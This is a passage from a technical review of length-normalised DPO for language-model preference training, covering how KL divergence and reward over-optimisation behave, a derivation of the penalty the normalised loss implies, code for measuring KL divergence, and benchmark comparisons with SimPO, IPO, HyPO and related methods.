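Published accounts differ on the origin of length-normalised DPO. Lambert and colleagues, who used it to train the Tülu 3 models, credit the idea to the original DPO paper and add that nobody had found successful settings for it until Meng and colleagues did. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the DPO paper, where Rafailov and colleagues do not divide by length in their loss, gradient or printed code.

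Averaging log-probabilities over tokens was already common elsewhere. Meng and colleagues note its use in beam search, which generates text by keeping and ranking several candidate continuations, and in scoring multiple-choice answers. RRHF, an earlier preference-training method, also compared responses by average log-probability, without dividing by a reference model's probabilities.

Meng and colleagues give the full length-normalised DPO loss in an appendix to their SimPO paper. They dated the appendix 7 July 2024 and wrote it after other researchers asked whether SimPO's components would also improve DPO. Ahrabian and colleagues introduced the same loss as LN-DPO and describe the July appendix as concurrent work. Hugging Face credits the normalisation to the SimPO paper, which fits this record better than the credit in *Tülu 3* does. However, SimPO is a different loss, and the paper covers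 normalised DPO only in the appendix.

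## What keeps the policy near the reference model, and how firmly

A preference dataset typically contains tens of thousands of pairs, a tiny sample of the responses a language model could write. Training has to extrapolate from these pairs, and the extrapolation becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the kind of response the judges saw. A large change to the policy can also damage the grammar, knowledge and skills of the reference model, which the pairs barely cover.

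Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, with plain DPO. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, statistically corrected for response length, rose from 26.0% to 28.4%, but its average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations marked out of ten, fell from 8.10 to 7.75, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 74.9% to 73.6%. Four other benchmarks improved slightly. The differences are small and come from one model, but they illustrate how a policy can get worse at some tasks while improving at what the judges reward.

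### Rising reward and falling quality

The classic measurements of this problem, called over-optimisation, come from RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because human labels were too expensive. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them, and then trained the policy against the smaller models' scores. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

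With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed this curve closely:

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The score starts at zero, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), where the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. If the formula still held that far out, the policy would be no better there than before training.

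Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Beyond that point, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for dataset size. Their results therefore give no formula for calculating a safe KL divergence from the number of comparisons.

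Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy stopped at a smaller KL divergence, but its gold score at a given divergence did not improve. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model but does not make any given distance safer.

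DPO has no separate reward model, but its win rate shows a similar rise and fall as KL divergence from the reference model grows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to the win rates of models trained with DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the win rate at a given KL divergence, but it did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

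A small KL divergence is not always safe either. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². Errors above 10,000 then occur in one response in 100 million. A policy that produces such responses once in a thousand gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.01 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses, it gains the same amount with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. In both cases, the true quality of its responses hardly changes.

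If the chance of an error above t is exp(−t), the first strategy requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails like these, a bound on the KL divergence also bounds the average reward. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit.

They then tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, the highest-scoring one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. This makes the worst case unlikely for those two models, although real errors are probably not independent of quality. The theorem applies to a policy that maximises a reward model's score, which DPO does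 not do, so for DPO it is mainly a warning that a low KL divergence guarantees little.

### How the loss limits the gap between two responses

Neither form of DPO computes a KL divergence during training. The reference model enters the loss only through the log-ratios of the two responses, and disagreement among the labels limits the gap between those log-ratios.

If judges prefer one response to another with probability p, the average loss is lowest at a margin of log[p / (1 − p)], where the minority labels' pull on the margin balances the majority's. Dividing the margin by β gives a gap in nats. For two responses of equal length, the table shows the gap between their whole-response log-ratios at which training would settle.

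| Share of judges choosing the better response | Margin | Plain DPO, β = 0.1 | Normalised DPO, β = 5, 100 tokens | Normalised DPO, β = 5, 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 32 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 11 | 22 | 88 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 22 | 44 | 176 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 46 | 92 | 368 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

At these settings, the normalised loss allows a larger gap than plain DPO, and its gap grows with length. The gap per token is the same for both lengths, for example 0.22 nats at 75% agreement.

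The flattening of the sigmoid has a weaker effect. It shrinks the policy's updates as the margin grows, but the gradient for a correctly ordered pair never reverses, so only opposing labels, on the same pair or on similar ones, can bring the margin back down.

The loss also does not constrain the probability of each response individually. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO and a related method control the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, but neither keeps the probability of each response near its reference value. If training lowers both log-ratios by 50 nats in a pair of equally long responses, the plain and normalised losses do not change.

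### The penalty behind the normalised loss

Plain DPO starts from an objective with a KL penalty. The length-normalised loss does not follow from that objective, so we ask whether it solves a constrained problem at all. We derive the answer ourselves, then check it against a published derivation.

A natural attempt is to divide each response's log-ratio in the penalty by its length. For a single prompt, the objective becomes:

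maximise over π: sum over y of π(y) × r(y) − β × sum over y of π(y) × log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] / |y|

The probabilities must sum to 1, so at the optimum the derivative with respect to each π(y) must equal the same constant, λ:

r(y) − (β/|y|) × (log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) = λ

The 1 inside the brackets comes from differentiating π log π. It also appears in the derivation with an ordinary KL penalty, but there it contributes the same β for every response and cancels in the comparison. Here it contributes β/|y|, which depends on length. Subtracting the equation for the rejected response from that for the chosen one gives:

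r(chosen) − r(rejected) = margin of normalised DPO + β × (1/|chosen| − 1/|rejected|)

At β = 5, the extra term is 5 × (0.01 − 0.0025) = 0.0375 for a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 400. It can be much larger when a response is very short, reaching 0.95 for a chosen response of 5 tokens and a rejected one of 100. The normalised loss omits this term, so its solution is close to that of the weighted problem for long responses but clearly different for short ones.

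A more basic defect of the weighted penalty is that it can be negative. Suppose the reference model gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 400. The table compares two policies that move 0.1 of probability between them in opposite directions, with the length-weighted penalties in thousandths.

| | Short 0.4, long 0.6 | Short 0.6, long 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, in nats | 0.020 | 0.020 |
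| Weighted penalty, × 1,000 | −0.62 | 0.87 |
| Corrected penalty, × 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

A true KL divergence is never negative, but the weighted penalty is negative for the first policy, so it rewards moving towards the longer response. This is because each nat of the short response's negative log-ratio counts four times as much as each nat of the long response's positive one.

The last row of the table comes from a small correction that removes both problems:

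corrected penalty = sum over y of (π(y) × log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − π(y) + π_ref(y)) / |y|

Each term in brackets is zero when π(y) equals π_ref(y) and positive otherwise, so the penalty is zero only when the policy matches the reference model. The added terms matter only because of the division by length; without it, they would sum to zero and leave the ordinary KL divergence. Differentiating −π(y) also gives a −1 that cancels the 1 from differentiating the KL term, so the reward difference at the optimum is exactly the margin of normalised DPO.

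The normalised loss therefore does solve a constrained problem, under the same conditions on the data and the policy as plain DPO. Its penalty is a length-weighted relative of the KL divergence, and its optimum is:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(|y| × (r(y) − c) / β)

The constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. With a cap on response length, exactly one value of c does this, and it lies between the lowest and highest rewards.

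Under the formula, the constraint weakens as responses get longer. At β = 5, a reward 0.05 above c gives a 100-token response a log-ratio of 1, which multiplies its probability by 2.7. A 400-token response with the same reward gets a log-ratio of 4, which multiplies its probability by 55. Both log-ratios average 0.01 nats per token. *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* takes the same per-token view and connects length normalisation with reinforcement-learning methods that maximise average rather than total reward.

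The corrected penalty also limits the ordinary KL divergence to at most the maximum length times the range of the rewards, divided by β. This is because the optimum must score at least as well as the reference model, so its penalty cannot exceed the reward range divided by β, and each term of the penalty is at least the corresponding KL term divided by the maximum length. With rewards that span 2 points, a maximum of 400 tokens and β = 5, the limit is 160 nats. For plain DPO at β = 0.1, it is 20 nats at any length.

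*Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss differently. It transforms a policy by raising each response's probability to the power 1/|y| and rescaling the results to sum to 1. It then finds the best transformed policy under an ordinary KL penalty towards the transformed reference model, and reverses the transformation. The resulting reward is β times the average log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt, with no β/|y| term. This agrees with the result for the corrected penalty and confirms that the extra term comes from the uncorrected one. The paper's printed formula for reversing the transformation is wrong when responses differ in length, but the loss does not depend on it.

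Their penalty is a true KL divergence, but between transformed distributions that nobody samples from. The transformation flattens the policy so much that nonsense gets most of the probability. Even if the token probabilities of a typical 100-token string had a geometric mean of one in a billion, the 10⁴⁷⁰ or so strings of that length in GPT-2's vocabulary would together far outweigh every sensible response. The corrected penalty compares the policy and the reference model directly, so it is easier to relate to the text the policy writes.

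### Labels that never vary

All of this assumes that the reward difference between two responses is finite. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) examine the case where every label favours the same response. The Bradley-Terry model can fit such labels only with an infinite reward difference. Plain DPO therefore lowers the rejected response's probability towards zero, because an infinite reward difference outweighs the penalty for leaving the reference model at any finite β.

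One experiment used three responses and compared each pair once. The first response beat both others, and the second beat the third. A small policy was trained for 18,000 steps, and the experiment was repeated ten times. At every β tested, DPO ended up giving almost all the probability to the first response.

Dividing by length does not remove the problem, since the sigmoid still never reaches 1. But the chosen response can add only a limited amount to the margin. If the reference model gives that response an average log-probability of −0.8 per token, the response's average log-ratio can rise to at most 0.8, when the policy gives every token probability 1. At β = 5, this adds at most 4 to the margin. Any further growth has to come from lowering the log-probability of the rejected response, which has no lower bound.

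Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error. IPO trains the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target of 1/(2τ), where τ plays the role of β. Once the difference exceeds the target, the loss increases and the gradient reverses, even if all the labels agree. If two responses start with equal probability and the labels always favour the first, its optimal probability is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1. Under DPO, this probability approaches 1 in all three cases.

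IPO therefore restores control over the gap, but not over the probability of each response. The gap is still smaller when judges disagree than when they are unanimous. If a share p of the judges choose the better response in a single pair, the squared error is lowest at a gap of (2p − 1)/(2τ), which is half the target at 75% agreement and zero at 50%.

RLHF faces the same infinite reward in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it often works better in practice because the reward model underfits. A regularised network gives a finite score even to a response that always wins, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy near the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model and therefore lacks this protection. Their experiments use a handful of responses and no language model, so they demonstrate the mechanism but not how often it matters in practice.

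### Responses that the data leave out

Even if the labels on each pair are informative, the loss is computed only on responses in the dataset. Song and colleagues analyse this through coverage, the extent to which the data include the responses that a policy might generate. They prove that DPO needs the reference model to cover every possible policy. Otherwise, the trained policy can fit the rewards well on the data and still have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model.

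Their example has three responses, of which the reference model can produce only two. Suppose that, with β = 0.1, DPO underestimates the rewards of those two by 0.1 each. The difference between their rewards is still correct, so the error does not change the loss. However, both log-ratios are 1 nat too low, so the two responses have a total probability of exp(−1), or about 0.37. The remaining 0.63 goes to the third response, which the reference model cannot produce and no judge has seen.

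The same error has a larger effect under the normalised loss when responses are long. At β = 5, an implicit reward that is 0.1 too low means the average log-ratio per token is 0.02 too low. The total log-ratio is then 2 nats too low for a 100-token response and 8 nats too low for a 400-token response. If every covered response had 400 tokens, their total probability would fall to 0.0003.

Real language models give every response a nonzero probability, so the KL divergence of a real policy is finite, though it can still be very large. Sharing parameters across responses may also help. Song and colleagues show with a small example that this can move probability to a good response that is missing from the data.

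RLHF has a stronger guarantee than DPO because it samples from the policy during training, so it can measure and penalise departures from the reference model wherever they occur. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β, because a larger penalty would outweigh any possible gain in reward. The same argument gave the limits of 20 and 160 nats above. DPO approaches its limit only if the data are rich enough to determine the optimal policy.

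Song and colleagues tested a hybrid called HyPO. At each step, it computes the DPO loss on a batch of pairs, samples new responses from the policy, and adds a penalty based on their log-ratios. HyPO needs no reward model and no labels for the new responses, but sampling takes extra time. The researchers trained two sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. The last column divides the KL divergence by 53, which gives a lower bound on the divergence per token.

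| Model and method | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | KL per response, in nats | KL per token, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 | 0.85 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 | 0.51 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 | 1.30 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 | 0.92 |

The explicit penalty reduced the KL divergence by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one, and the summaries improved. The DPO policies had moved far from the reference model. At 0.85 nats per token, the policy gives its own tokens on average more than twice the probability the reference model does. HyPO also raised the Llama model's length-corrected win rate to 30.7% and left its MT-Bench score, at 8.09, almost the same as before training.

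An option that takes less compute is to add a loss term that depends on each response separately. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small models from Liquid AI, combines a length-normalised DPO loss with an "absolute" term, weighted at 0.2, based on the implicit rewards themselves. According to the report, this term can anchor the probabilities of responses, which a difference between two rewards cannot do. It still acts only on responses in the dataset, so it does not solve the coverage problem.

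### A penalty that grows faster

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL divergence is the wrong penalty for offline training, because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. A policy that puts 1% of its probability on a response to which the reference model assigns probability exp(−100) can have a KL divergence of less than 1 nat. The reference model would practically never produce that response, so the data contain no information about it.

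χPO adds a chi-squared divergence, which grows with the average ratio π/π_ref under the policy. The change to the DPO loss is small. χPO replaces the log-ratio with the sum of the ratio and the log-ratio, and it clips the resulting margin to a fixed range.

Suppose the reference model produces a certain response once in a million times, and the reward model or the labels overrate it by 1 point relative to all the others. At β = 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum multiplies its probability by about exp(10), or 22,000, so it makes up about 2% of the policy's output. With the mixed penalty, the factor is about 9, and the response remains rarer than one in 100,000.

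Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the good policy it is meant to match. For DPO, the amount depends on the worst-covered policy the network could represent. They also construct a case in which every β for DPO either permits over-optimisation or keeps the policy too close to the reference model, while a suitable β for χPO avoids both problems. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, implicit rewards of limited size, and a network that can represent the optimum.

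χPO may be hard to apply to long responses. A change of only 0.05 nats per token gives a 400-token response a log-ratio of 20 and a probability ratio of nearly 500 million. The probability ratio then dominates the log-ratio, the margin soon reaches the clipping limit, and the pair stops contributing to the gradient. Huang and colleagues tested χPO on much shorter responses, which were summaries of Reddit posts. Their guarantee also concerns whole-response probabilities, so it does not apply to a loss that divides by length.

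### Small steps and few epochs

DPO usually produces a working model even though its loss constrains the policy so loosely, largely because training stops early. Preference training often lasts only one or two epochs (passes through the training data).

Suppose the margin m of a single pair with unanimous labels grows at a rate proportional to the error term σ(−m). The time to reach m is then proportional to m + exp(m) − 1, so reaching a margin of 5 takes about 18 times as long as reaching 2, and reaching 10 takes about 145 times as long as reaching 5. A short run therefore cannot reach the infinite margin that would minimise the loss. This slowdown helps keep the policy near the reference model, but optimisers such as AdamW weaken it because they partly rescale shrinking gradients back to their earlier size.

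The learning rate also limits how far the policy can move from the reference model. Apart from a small amount of weight decay, AdamW changes each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate in each step, so 1,200 steps at a rate of 10⁻⁶ change each parameter by at most about 0.001. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance the parameters have moved, so halving the learning rate can cut it to about a quarter. Gao and colleagues likewise found that, without a penalty, the KL divergence in their PPO runs grew approximately with the square of the number of steps.

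SimPO's loss has no reference model, but Meng and colleagues still measured a reasonably small KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. They credit the small learning rate, a dataset that covers varied tasks, and the ability of large models to learn from new data without forgetting what they know. Raising β lowered the divergence for both DPO and SimPO, although in SimPO β does not multiply any reference term. A larger β makes the sigmoid flatten after a smaller change in the log-probabilities, so training slows sooner.

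This is good evidence that a short run can stay close to the reference model without an explicit constraint. But the evidence is limited because Meng and colleagues measured this on the chosen responses of held-out pairs, while the coverage problem concerns responses that the policy writes and the dataset lacks.

The protection weakens with longer training. When Song and colleagues trained DPO and HyPO for five epochs, the DPO policy's KL divergence from the reference model rose much more than HyPO's. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on summaries for two epochs, with the learning rate and number of steps from the example above. The best β was 0.1 for plain DPO and 3 for the normalised form. By the end of training, some summaries finished in long strings of question marks and exclamation marks.

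Both losses failed in this way, but the failure was more marked with normalisation, even though the normalised loss had balanced reward and length better during the first epoch and a half. The scores came from a reward model and the experiment covers only one dataset, but the result is still direct evidence that training with length normalisation needs to be stopped in time.

### Measuring the distance

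The training loss does not show the KL divergence, so a practitioner has to measure it separately, on responses generated by the current policy. This involves sampling one response to each of a few hundred prompts from outside the training set, then computing the log-probability of each response under both the policy and the reference model. The average whole-response log-ratio estimates the KL divergence per response. The responses have to be sampled at temperature 1 and without discarding unlikely tokens, because other settings change the distribution being sampled.

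Responses in the preference dataset are unsuitable for estimating the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, KL(π_θ‖π_ref). If the reference model generated them, their average log-ratio, log(π_θ/π_ref), estimates the negative of the divergence in the opposite direction, −KL(π_ref‖π_θ). On new pairs from the same source, this average should therefore be zero or negative even when training goes well.

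Individual log-ratios vary widely, and some are negative. If their standard deviation is 10 nats, 400 responses give a standard error of 0.5 nats. A more precise method computes the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions at each position, which uses the whole vocabulary instead of only the token the policy sampled. The sum of these divergences over a response has the same expected value as the whole-response log-ratio.

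```python
import torch

@torch.no_grad()
def measure_kl(policy_logits, ref_logits, mask):
    # both models' logits on responses freshly sampled from the policy
    # mask is 1 on response tokens and the end token, 0 elsewhere
    logp = policy_logits[:, :-1].log_softmax(-1)
    logq = ref_logits[:, :-1].log_softmax(-1)
    mask = mask[:, 1:]
    kl = (logp.exp() * (logp - logq)).sum(-1) * mask
    per_response = kl.sum(-1).mean()
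    per_token = kl.sum() / mask.sum()
    return per_response, per_token
```

KL divergence from the reference model is useful both per response and per token. The per-response figure is the quantity in the RLHF objective, but it can rise simply because the policy has started to write longer responses. The per-token figure distinguishes longer responses from larger changes in how the policy predicts each token.

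The code divides the total divergence by the total number of tokens, which gives a different result from averaging each response's per-token figure. If one response has a log-ratio of 3 over 100 tokens and another has 4 over 400, the first method gives 7/500, or 0.014 nats per token, and the second gives the average of 0.03 and 0.01, or 0.02. The second method estimates the uncorrected weighted penalty derived earlier, which can be negative even when the policy has moved away from the reference model.

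No single value of the KL divergence from the reference model separates a safe policy from an unsafe one. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses produces a divergence of only about 5.9 nats. They add that some changes increase the divergence without affecting reward, while small, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour substantially. The measurement is therefore most informative within one training setup. Recording it at each checkpoint, alongside an independent judgement of quality, shows at what distance the responses stop improving.

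## Choosing the loss: evidence for and against length normalisation

Models trained with plain DPO often write longer responses than those in their training data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two sets of human preferences, one for Anthropic dialogues and one for Reddit summaries. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogues, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summaries. Despite these small differences, the trained models wrote responses about twice as long on average as those in the data, and lower values of β gave longer responses.

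The cause is hard to see in the training pairs, where the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length. On responses that the trained policy wrote, however, length explained between 30% and 46% of the variation in implicit reward. The policy extrapolates a weak preference for length far beyond the responses in the dataset, which is another instance of the coverage problem.

In a dialogue run at β = 0.1, responses became almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at the same point, and further training increased only length and KL divergence. When Park and colleagues added a penalty on length, the win rate kept rising for two epochs. It ended higher than plain DPO's, with less than 40% of the KL divergence and almost half the length. GPT-4 tends to favour long responses,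 so its bias is unlikely to explain a gain from shorter ones. However, the experiments cover one model size and use only 256 sampled responses per setting.

### Does the reference model already correct for length?

The earlier correlations between length and average log-probability (0.82 with neither correction, 0.59 for plain DPO and 0.34 for SimPO) suggest that the reference model only partly corrects for length. Meng and colleagues found that the SFT model's correlation was already close to SimPO's, so the right baseline is the SFT model's correlation rather than zero. Compared with that baseline, plain DPO strengthened the correlation and SimPO left it roughly unchanged.

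These correlations describe the probabilities of held-out responses and are a poor guide to how much a model writes. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's responses were longer than plain DPO's for three of the four models tested, by 26% in one case, and 3% shorter for the fourth.

Removing the division by length from SimPO gives clearer evidence that a reference model partly corrects for length. SimPO has no reference model, so only the division corrects for length. Without it, SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% on one Mistral model and from 32.1% to 19.1% on another. The models trained without the division produced long, repetitive text.

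The more relevant experiment for DPO divides by length but keeps the reference model. Meng and colleagues ran it in two settings. In the Base setting, they ran SFT on a pretrained model and then trained it on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a range of other models. In the Instruct setting, they started from a released chat model, sampled five responses from it for each prompt, and paired the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. R-DPO is DPO with the length penalty that Park and colleagues proposed.

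| | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| Plain DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| Normalised DPO | 21.0% | 21.7% | not tested | not tested |
| R-DPO | 17.4% | 27.3% | 17.6% | 41.1% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

On AlpacaEval, normalisation raised DPO's win rate by 5.9 points in one setting and lowered it by 5.1 in the other. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts with a language model as judge, the win rate rose from 10.4% to 15.2% in the Base setting and fell from 16.3% to 15.6% in the Instruct setting. The standard deviation of the AlpacaEval win rates is only 1.0 to 1.4 points, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the changes on that benchmark. Results also vary between training runs, and one run per setting is not enough to estimate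 that variation.

Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since chosen responses are noticeably longer than rejected ones in the Base setting but comparable in length in the Instruct setting. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the Llama 3 versions of these datasets. In UltraFeedback, chosen responses average 269 tokens and rejected ones 235. In the pairs that Llama 3 Instruct generated, the averages are 357 and 366.

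Balanced response lengths explain why normalisation brought no gain, but not why it did harm. When both responses in a pair have the same length, normalised DPO is plain DPO with a different β, so a poorly chosen β could account for the harm. Normalisation also reduces the influence of prompts with long responses, which could be another cause. Even when chosen and rejected responses have similar average lengths, the lengths within individual pairs can differ greatly.

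### A large search over settings

These comparisons depend on how well each method is tuned. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with plain DPO, normalised DPO and SimPO over a grid of settings. They varied β, the learning rate and the number of epochs, and for SimPO also the target margin. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU hours, or two weeks on their cluster of 256 GPUs.

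The training and test data came from different sources, to imitate the public release of a model. The models trained on a filtered version of SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety and helpfulness, and answered prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data in at most 256 tokens. A separate reward model scored the responses. The table compares the best run of each method, with changes relative to plain DPO.

| | Plain DPO | Normalised DPO | SimPO |
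|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward-model score | 1.6 | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| Mean length, in tokens | 119.8 | −15.9% | −22.9% |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55.0 | −26.0% | −20.7% |
| Wins against the dataset's chosen responses | 77.1% | +0.8% | +3.1% |
| Wins against the SFT model | 60.7% | +2.1% | +5.0% |

At their best, plain and normalised DPO were equally good by the reward model's scores. In a direct comparison, the normalised model won 49.5% of prompts and lost 49.0%. Normalisation's benefits were shorter responses and lower KL divergence, and more than half of the fall in KL divergence is associated with the shorter responses. Divided by mean length, the divergence is 0.46 nats per token for plain DPO and 0.40 for normalised DPO, a fall of 12%. SimPO's figure is 0.47, so its lower total comes entirely from its shorter responses. These figures are useful for comparing methods but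 are not exact KL estimates, because the responses were sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

The study also found that normalised DPO was less sensitive to its settings. Plain DPO's performance dropped sharply between its best run and its 75th-percentile run, while the other two methods' performance dropped less. This matters to anyone who can do only a few runs. Normalised DPO's advantage in length was less robust. Among the top quarter of runs, it produced more very long responses than plain DPO.

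The difference in sensitivity partly reflects the grids. Plain DPO's β values spanned a 50-fold range, equivalent at 120 tokens to normalised values from 1.2 to 60. The normalised grid stopped at 3.5, so much of plain DPO's grid imposed a far stronger penalty than any value in the normalised grid. Ahrabian and colleagues widened each range until results levelled off or became extremely variable. This is a reasonable way to find the best run, but it does not give each method an equally difficult grid. They also report that many plain DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model, as expected if β was too high. For the same reason, plain DPO had the lowest KL divergence among the top 10% of runs.

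Most of the best normalised runs used a β between 1 and 2. For plain DPO, lower values gave higher but more variable scores, and 0.05 was the best compromise. Overall, the study recommends trying SimPO first and normalised DPO second. It recommends normalised DPO over SimPO where drift from the starting model could damage other abilities, since SimPO has no reference model to limit that drift.

### The Tülu 3 comparison

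Lambert and colleagues compared several algorithms before choosing normalised DPO for Tülu 3. The table gives each run's average score over a set of benchmarks.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT model, before preference training | 55.7 |
| Plain DPO | 55.2 |
| PPO, two runs | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| SimPO, two runs | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| Normalised DPO, several runs | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Length-normalised DPO was the only kind of preference training whose best run improved on the SFT model. That result was a sensible reason to choose the recipe, but it is weak evidence that dividing by length caused the improvement.

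One reason is that normalised DPO had more trials. Its scores varied by 10.5 points depending on the settings, five times its 2.1-point lead over plain DPO. If a method's scores varied across settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of six runs would beat a single run of the same method by about 2.5 points on average.

The winning run also trained for one epoch, while the plain DPO run trained for three. Over-optimisation can set in within two epochs, so the shorter training may explain some or all of the gain. The two runs' β values also differed in effective strength. Isolating the effect of normalisation would require a one-epoch plain DPO run with its own search over β.

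Tülu 3's evaluation suite mainly tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and safety, and AlpacaEval 2 is its only length-corrected test of general chat quality. An average over such a suite can show damage to a model's abilities, but it is a poor measure of whether normalisation makes responses more concise.

### Contrary evidence from 2026

The most recent evidence against normalisation comes from AttentionPO, a method that gives some tokens more weight than others. Huang and colleagues ask the reference model which of two responses is better and measure how much attention it gives each token while judging. They convert these measurements into weights that sum to 1 over a response. The implicit reward is the product of β, the response's length and the weighted average of its token log-ratios. Giving every token equal weight would produce plain DPO, and also removing the length factor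 would produce normalised DPO.

The researchers tested that removal on Llama 3 Instruct. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, so the scores are not comparable with those in the SimPO paper.

| | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 33.6% | 32.6% | 6.78 | 37.6% |
| Plain DPO | 49.0% | 44.7% | 6.73 | 54.0% |
| AttentionPO | 60.8% | 58.3% | 7.19 | 52.1% |
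| AttentionPO, normalised | 62.0% | 55.7% | 6.79 | 44.6% |

Normalisation lowered the Arena-Hard win rate by 7.5 points and the MT-Bench score by 0.4. A weaker penalty doesn't convincingly explain these drops, because Huang and colleagues raised β from 0.005 to 2.0 to compensate for the normalisation. The exact conversion would be 1.8 for responses of 360 tokens, roughly the average in their data.

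They suggest instead that the normalised loss maximises the average reward per token, even if this lowers the total reward. This is only one interpretation, because the corrected penalty in the previous section leads to the same loss and leaves the reward for the whole response unchanged.

A simpler possibility is that the normalised model wrote less. Its length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose slightly while its uncorrected win rate fell, as would happen if its responses were shorter. Arena-Hard had no length correction, and Meng and colleagues suspect that it favours long responses. They also found that MT-Bench, with only 80 questions, distinguishes poorly between methods. Even so, a 7.5-point fall is large enough to take seriously, particularly for users who want detailed technical answers.

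The result is large, but it comes from a weighted loss on a single model, with pairs whose chosen and rejected responses have almost equal average lengths. The fall on Mistral Instruct came from the same kind of data. Two cases don't establish a rule, but both are consistent with normalisation helping mainly when chosen responses are longer.

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) is more favourable to length normalisation. It sorted the changes made by more than ten DPO variants into seven types and tested which ones improved results. Normalisation was among those it kept, and it shortened responses whatever the value of β. The combined method raised Llama 3 Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 51.7%. Because the method also uses a modified reference model and a weighting that varies between prompts, this gain does not isolate the effect of normalisation.

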